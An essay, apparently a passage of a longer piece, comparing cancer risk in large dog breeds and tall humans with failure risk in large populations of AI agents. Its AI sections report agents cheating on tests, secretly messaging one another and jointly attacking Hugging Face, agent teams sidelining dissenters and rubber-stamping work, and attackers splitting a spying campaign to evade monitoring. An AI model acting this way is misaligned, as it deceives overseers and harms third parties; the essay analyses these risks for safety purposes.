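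A longer life should raise a breed's cancer share. If a cancer needs four driver mutations, living 10.7 years instead of 9.4 would raise the share by about two-thirds. A low share is therefore more surprising in a long-lived large breed than in a short-lived one. If other records confirmed the Tibetan mastiff's low share, it would be good evidence that a large breed can have strong cancer suppression, but not that the suppression is due to the breed's age.

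The results for lifespan and litter size cover all seven ancient breeds. The table shows the figures from the study's 2025 preprint next to the lifespan from Nunney's formula and the litter size da Silva's regression gives for a modern breed of the same weight.

| Breed | Weight | Litter size | Expected litter size | Lifespan | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basenji | 10 kg | 4.8 | 5.2 | 13.5 years | 12.5 years |
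| New Guinea singing dog | 12 kg | 4.0 | 5.3 | 15 years | 12.4 years |
| Dingo | 14 kg | 5.0 | 5.6 | 15 years | 12.2 years |
| Jindo | 18 kg | 6.0 | 6.1 | 14.5 years | 11.8 years |
| Chow chow | 26 kg | 4.4 | 6.7 | 10 years | 11.2 years |
| Greenland sledge dog | 37 kg | 5.6 | 7.3 | 11 years | 10.3 years |
| Tibetan mastiff | 49 kg | 9.0 | 7.8 | 11 years | 9.4 years |

The three breeds that most exceed their expected lifespan weigh only 12 to 18 kg. A delay in evolving cancer suppression after dogs grew larger cannot explain this, because modern breeds of that weight are smaller than their ancestors and should have more suppression than they need. Da Silva found no sign that the lifespan gap between ancient and modern breeds widens with size, as it should if modern breeds die younger because their cancer suppression has not caught up with their growth. Seven breeds are too few to rule out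 some widening, but such a delay would still not explain the gap among small dogs.

The Tibetan mastiff also appears to contradict the prediction that stronger cancer suppression comes with smaller litters. It is the heaviest of the seven breeds and supposedly the best protected against cancer for its size, yet the preprint lists a larger litter for it than would be expected for a modern breed of its weight. The litter figure comes from a pet-care website, so it may be wrong.

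Differences in how lifespans were recorded could also have produced much of the gap between ancient and modern breeds. Most of the lifespans in the table are midpoints of ranges from kennel clubs, zoos and similar sources, while those of modern breeds are averages from records of actual deaths. Da Silva considers the two comparable because both describe how long a dog can live if it avoids accidents. But the American and British lifespan formulas that Nunney combined differ by 1.4 years, so two sources can differ by as much as ancient and modern breeds do.

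Inbreeding is another possible explanation. Da Silva says there is no evidence that ancient breeds live longer because they are less inbred, and points out that less inbreeding would not explain their small litters. However, Nunney and Kraus both found that inbred breeds live shorter lives than expected for their size. Nunney also cites a study in which mixed-breed dogs lived about 1.2 years longer than purebred dogs of similar size, though Urfer puts the difference for large dogs at a few months at most. Da Silva did not compare how inbred the ancient and modern breeds were, so his data cannot show whether inbreeding explains the difference in lifespan.

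The correction for shared ancestry does not solve these problems. Da Silva drew the family tree with all modern breeds splitting at once from one ancestor 200 years ago, so they form a single branch. Anything European breeders did differently would look like an effect of breed age. For example, they may have chosen more fertile females, which would make the litters of ancient breeds look small even if cancer suppression did not reduce litter size.

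Da Silva also found that neither a breed's lifespan nor its litter size helped to predict its cancer share once he had allowed for weight and breed age. The long lives and small litters of ancient breeds fit the adaptive lag hypothesis, but the data do not connect either trait to cancer. The study seems to have no published reply yet.

### Selection against cancer in dogs

The Scottish deerhound shows that a breed can have plenty of inherited variation in cancer risk without evolving better protection. Osteosarcoma causes about 15 to 20% of deerhound deaths. Nunney cites a heritability of 0.69, meaning genetic differences account for about 69% of the variation in risk between dogs in the breed. That much inherited variation should make selection against the disease effective, but 80% of cases appear after age 7, when most dogs have finished breeding.

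A rough calculation shows how much the age at which a cancer appears affects selection against it. Suppose that the tendency to develop osteosarcoma follows a bell curve, that the 17.5% of deerhounds with the strongest tendency die of it, and that the heritability of this tendency is 0.69. If breeders could use only dogs that would never get the disease, the proportion dying of it would fall to about 12.5% in one generation and below 8% in three, or roughly 12 years. If they could exclude only the fifth of affected dogs that become ill by age 7, it would fall to about 16.6% in one generation. Even this is optimistic, because some of those dogs have puppies before they become ill.

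For osteosarcoma, the main obstacle is that breeders cannot tell early enough which dogs are at risk. Deerhounds provide only limited evidence about large dogs in general. The 80% figure seems to describe dogs of all breeds, and deerhounds may well get the disease younger. Their high risk may also come from a few harmful variants specific to the breed, which selection could remove more easily than it could strengthen suppression of all cancers.

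Da Silva argues that selection against cancer is stronger than Nunney supposes. Across 82 breeds, cancer caused about 12% of deaths at age 2, 34% at age 6 and a peak of 41% at age 10. But these are shares of deaths, and few dogs die at 6. According to the survival figures da Silva uses, about 7% of giant dogs alive at age 5 die in the following year. If cancer causes a third of those deaths, it kills just over 2% of giant dogs that year. This is enough for selection to act on, but much less than 34%.

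Large dogs also tend to get cancer younger (*Age at Tumor Diagnosis in 14,636 Canine Cases*), so the weak-selection argument is less convincing for a Great Dane than for an average-sized dog.

Da Silva estimated the strength of selection by calculating how many puppies a female could expect to have between the ages of 2 and 6, allowing for the chance that she dies first. The figure was 36.8 for giant breeds (over 45 kg) and 39.6 for large breeds (25 to 45 kg). If stronger suppression gave giant dogs the survival and litter sizes of large dogs, they would gain 2.8 puppies, or about 8%. In a breed with an effective population size of 100, selection outweighs chance if the advantage is above about 0.5%, so an 8% advantage would be more than enough for selection to favor stronger suppression.

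The 8% is probably too high, because about a third of the gain comes from litter size rather than better survival. At ages 5 and 6, giant breeds' litters become smaller, and large breeds have larger litters than they do. If giant dogs survived as well as large ones but kept their own litter sizes, they would have 38.7 puppies, a gain of 5%. Cancer also doesn't cause all of the extra deaths in giant breeds. Da Silva treats it as the only cause of death that rises with breed size, but Fleming and colleagues found that larger breeds also die more often of digestive and musculoskeletal problems.

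Stronger cancer suppression could lose its advantage if it also made litters smaller. At 50 kg, da Silva's ancient breeds have litters about 12% smaller than modern ones. If stronger suppression reduced giant dogs' litters by that much, each female would have about 34 puppies even with better survival, 8% fewer than now. Selection during the usual breeding years would then work against stronger suppression. If ancient breeds have small litters for another reason, suppression may reduce litter size less, and selection could still favour it. In either case, the number of puppies that go on to breed depends more on breeders' choices than on how many a female could have.

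### Recent gains in human height

Europeans' average height rose by 10 cm in only about four generations. If men's average rose from 165 to 175 cm, Nunney's formula implies that they now have about 12% more cells. The same gain in women, from 152 to 162 cm, implies about 14% more. These increases fit the 10 to 15% rise in cancer incidence that Green and colleagues estimated.

Cancer suppression in humans cannot have adapted to this change. Even a variant that gave people 8% more children per copy would increase from 1% to only about 1.4% of the gene pool in four generations. The real advantage would be far smaller. If 1% of people die of cancer before they finish having children, and the extra height raises this to 1.12%, a variant that reversed the increase would give people about 0.12% more children. That variant would take nearly 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years, to go from 1%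 of the gene pool to half.

Cancer suppression in Europeans therefore probably lags slightly behind their height. This lag can explain why the whole population gets more cancer than it would if it had stayed shorter, but not why a woman of 170 cm has a higher risk than a woman of 160 cm in the same population. Stronger suppression would protect both women, so even after 100,000 years at the present average height, the relative difference in their risk should remain about the same.

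Cancers in young people also support the shared-gene-pool explanation. Selection acts most strongly against diseases that kill before people have children, and it has kept osteosarcoma rare in teenagers, yet the tallest teenagers get it more often than shorter ones. The risk of colorectal cancer at unusually young ages also rises with height, about as much as the risk of colorectal cancer in general. Wirén and colleagues found no such rise for breast cancer diagnosed before 50, but neither a lack of time nor weak selection explains this exception.

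### Why large dogs get more cancer than small ones

Breeders keep dog breeds apart, so a large breed could evolve better cancer suppression than a small one. But the modern European breeds descend from closely related dogs, so they started with about the same suppression.

Most cancer in dogs does not result from a recent increase in body size. Breeds of about 35 kg are no heavier than their wild ancestors, but they have some of the highest cancer shares. *Comparative Genetics of Canine and Human Cancers* notes that wolves live about three to five years on average in the wild, where biologists rarely find cancer. In captivity they live much longer, and cancer causes close to half of their deaths. Dogs seem to have inherited defences that work well enough for a short life in the wild but often fail in the longer life of a pet.

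If cancer suppression has lagged behind growth in body size, the lag could explain only the extra risk of breeds larger than wolves. These breeds have had at most about 50 generations to adapt, which would be too few even under fairly strong selection. But da Silva's comparison does not show that more time has helped, because only two of his seven ancient breeds are heavier than a wolf, and only one of those has cancer data.

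Weak selection is probably at least as important as a lack of time. The deerhound calculation suggests that breeders could greatly reduce one common cancer within a few generations if they knew which young dogs would develop it. If breeders keep choosing young dogs for their appearance, even another 200 years may not give large breeds much better protection. Giant breeds might be an exception, because more of them die of cancer during their breeding years. To test whether time matters more, researchers would need records of cancer by age from several breeds that have been large for centuries. If those breeds had less cancer before age 7 than new breeds of the same size, a lack of time would be the better explanation for the high risk in new breeds.

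## Does the argument apply to fast-growing populations of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. A company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, much as a body contains many cells with the same genes. If large dogs get more cancer because breeders enlarged them faster than their defences could evolve, safeguards that are adequate for a few AI agents might similarly fail when the number of agents grows faster than the safeguards improve.

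Nobody seems to have published this argument about AI agents using human height or dog breeds, so it is an inference from the biology, not a finding. The closest published argument is in *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), which uses cancer to explain how self-copying agents could each pass a safety check and still produce a population that breaks a safety limit. But having many agents can raise the risk even if they never copy themselves.

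### How risk grows with the number of agents

Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something seriously harmful in a given month, whatever the other agents do. The chance that at least one of N agents does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

If each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure each month, the chance that at least one of 30 agents fails in a given month is about 0.3%, or one such month in 28 years. For 30,000 agents, the chance is about 95%, with three harmful failures a month on average. To bring that back down to 0.3%, a developer would have to make each agent a thousand times safer, with a monthly failure chance of 1 in 10 million.

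The failure rate in this example is invented, but the larger number of agents is realistic. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action the agents take before it takes effect. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in the month. The block rate is not a failure rate, because some blocked actions may have been harmless and the monitor may have missed harmful ones.

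A second automatic system looks for problems after the agents have acted. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Automatic monitoring grows with the number of agents, but the number of transcripts people can review doesn't grow with it. If Anthropic ran a thousandth as many agents and they behaved the same way, the system would flag about 100 transcripts a week, and the same reviewers could read half of them.

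Even the automatic part only keeps protection per agent constant. Tall people, too, have the same protection per cell as short people, yet they get more cancer.

Making each agent a thousand times safer may be easier than it sounds. Suppose an agent can do serious harm only if four safeguards all fail, and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000. Improving each safeguard so that it fails one time in 56 would lower that chance to about 1 in 10 million, and so would adding three safeguards of the original quality. The improvements multiply, which is also why a few extra tumour suppressor genes could offset a thousandfold increase in cells.

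This works only if the safeguards have different weaknesses, because a second safeguard that misses everything the first one misses adds no protection. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model, or on models with similar training, share blind spots. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

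### A failure that many agents shared

The 95% figure also assumes that agents fail independently. An incident in July 2026 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong. OpenAI, another AI developer, was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and transcripts.

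The total of 700 does not by itself rule out independent failures. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, each might have had a 2.3% chance of joining an attack. At that rate, we would expect about 12 agents in a group of 533 to join. METR looked at 533 agents that were already exchanging messages before the attack, and more than 90% of them (at least 480) joined.

These agents were not a random sample. Most agents that looked for a way to communicate had received an impossible task by mistake and were already trying to cheat on the test. Many also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the main model was unreleased and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Either the shared model or the shared situation could have led the agents to behave alike without influencing one another.

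They probably also influenced one another. Their recorded reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers. The evidence does not show how many would have attacked Hugging Face if acting alone.

Adding agents has a different effect when their failures are shared. The table compares independent failures with the opposite extreme, a 1 in 10,000 chance each month that every agent fails together.

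| | 30 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures: chance of at least one | 0.3% | 95% |
| Independent failures: usual number of agents that fail, if any do | 1 | about 3 |
| Shared failure: chance that it happens | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Shared failure: number of agents that fail | 30 | 30,000 |

Whether agents fail independently or all together, the average number of failures is the same, at three a month for 30,000 agents. Adding agents makes independent failures more frequent, but it makes a shared failure larger without making it more likely. A developer might cope with three faulty agents every month but not with 30,000 at once.

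The Hugging Face attack fell between these extremes. A single agent set up the main channel that the others used, and over 50 agents joined it within a few hours. With more agents, it is more likely that one will start something like this, and there are more to join in. If 4% of agents would find the channel, a test with 30 agents would have only about one participant, with nobody to join it.

An infection would be a closer comparison than a cancer for how the group of agents in the attack grew. A tumour's cells descend from one original cell, and the tumour does not usually make the healthy cells around it cancerous. OpenAI had launched the agents separately, and they joined after they came into contact with the group.

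The attack is also poor evidence about how well ordinary safeguards work on large numbers of agents. Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. With those safeguards in place, the attack might have ended early or never begun.

### Teams of agents and single agents

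*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents under more controlled conditions, in experiments from April 2026. The same model worked either alone or as a team on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on real cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the other two, a software team built a system, one to recommend news articles and the other to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

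The consultancy's agents had separate roles, such as research director or cost analyst, and worked together by email. Other language models graded each proposal for business value and for compliance with the constitution, a set of principles that Anthropic publishes and uses to train Claude. For the software tasks, the researchers measured the results directly, for instance by counting the sepsis cases the system missed. They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

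With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals, but their proposals scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them also found the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

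The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow parts, and agents assigned only to search the web or forecast costs rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents raised concerns by email, but the others ignored these agents and then left them out of the discussion. In the software teams, agents that reviewed a colleague's work tended to approve it without checking it properly.

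The number of agents seems to have made little difference. Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consultancies, with 3 to 16 agents and various structures, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on how a team was organised. In a shorter account of the work, they add that the only team feature with a clear effect was the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics.

The experiments do not contradict the calculation for 30,000 agents. The largest teams were only about five times the size of the smallest, and the researchers measured the average quality of a team's work, not how often a rare failure occurred. The change that mattered in the experiments was from one agent to a team. The cell-number hypothesis has no real equivalent to this change, because the division of labor among cells is the same in large dogs as in small ones.

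The choice of model mattered much more than team size. When the researchers repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. The GPT models they tested showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The results show that safe agents can form a less safe team, but not that they usually do.

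### Safe agents in an unsafe group

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued more generally in August 2026 that a group does not necessarily have the properties of its members. For example, people may be unable to correct a group of agents even if each agent allows correction. His clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own and had separate Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not detect the campaign from the individual tasks.

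Groups of agents can do harm even when no single agent is faulty, which is a more basic problem for the comparison with cancer than shared failures are. The calculation for 30,000 agents counts faulty agents, just as the multistage model counts cancerous cells, so it predicts no harm if no agent is faulty. But in the spying campaign, each agent could act acceptably, given what it knew, while the group did harm. Making every agent a thousand times safer would not necessarily prevent that.

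Anderson is more cautious about the Hugging Face attack. He thinks the group made its members' behaviour worse, but acknowledges the agents would probably not have found one another unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have spread and strengthened a fault its members already had.

### What developers can do that evolution cannot

Developers can anticipate a problem before they increase the number of agents, whereas natural selection cannot prepare a species in advance for a larger body. But developers do not always act on what they know. Anderson notes that researchers had warned in 2025 about groups of rogue agents and about attackers who split harmful work into harmless-looking parts.

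Developers can also install a better model in every agent with one update, while even a strongly favoured gene variant takes dozens of generations to become common in a dog breed. The change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly removed the ethics gap in two of the three kinds of task. But a flaw in a new model also reaches every agent at once, whereas a harmful mutation starts in one animal.

Finally, developers can limit how many agents they run or switch them off, whereas an evolving species cannot stay small until its defences are ready. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. A developer that pauses may fall behind competitors that continue. Several company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, but they disagreed about how to achieve it.

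These differences make a long evolutionary delay a poor model for AI. If a developer knows about a failure and how to correct it, the correction can take days instead of centuries.

### The closer parallel in dogs

AI developers are more like dog breeders than like natural selection. Breeders decided how large their dogs should be, and they could also have bred against cancer. If large breeds get more cancer mainly because breeders do not select against it, extra time will not help those breeds. AI agents' safeguards likewise improve only when somebody finds the failures and corrects them, so weak selection is a closer parallel than adaptive lag.

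Breeders choose which dogs to breed before most cancers appear. Similarly, developers choose a model partly from tests of single agents, and these tests may miss a failure that becomes likely only when thousands of agents are running. If an agent fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of finding the failure, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 runs. Even that many runs of a single agent would not reveal a failure that occurs only in groups.

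Tests of groups of AI agents are still rare. Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the documents where developers report how they tested a new model. One was a set of basic tests of what several Claude Opus 5 agents could do together, and the other was a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

Selection for safety is weak in this respect but not absent. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development to safety work. The company warns that this is an imperfect measure, since some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Few dog breeders have had a comparable way to detect cancer risk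 in young dogs.

A delay could still matter if the number of agents grows very quickly. To keep the average number of independent failures constant, developers must halve each agent's chance of failure every time the number of agents doubles. If the number of agents doubled every six months but the chance of failure halved only once a year, the average number of failures would double every year. Slower growth would give developers more time to catch up, but this would help only if they used the time to find and correct failures.
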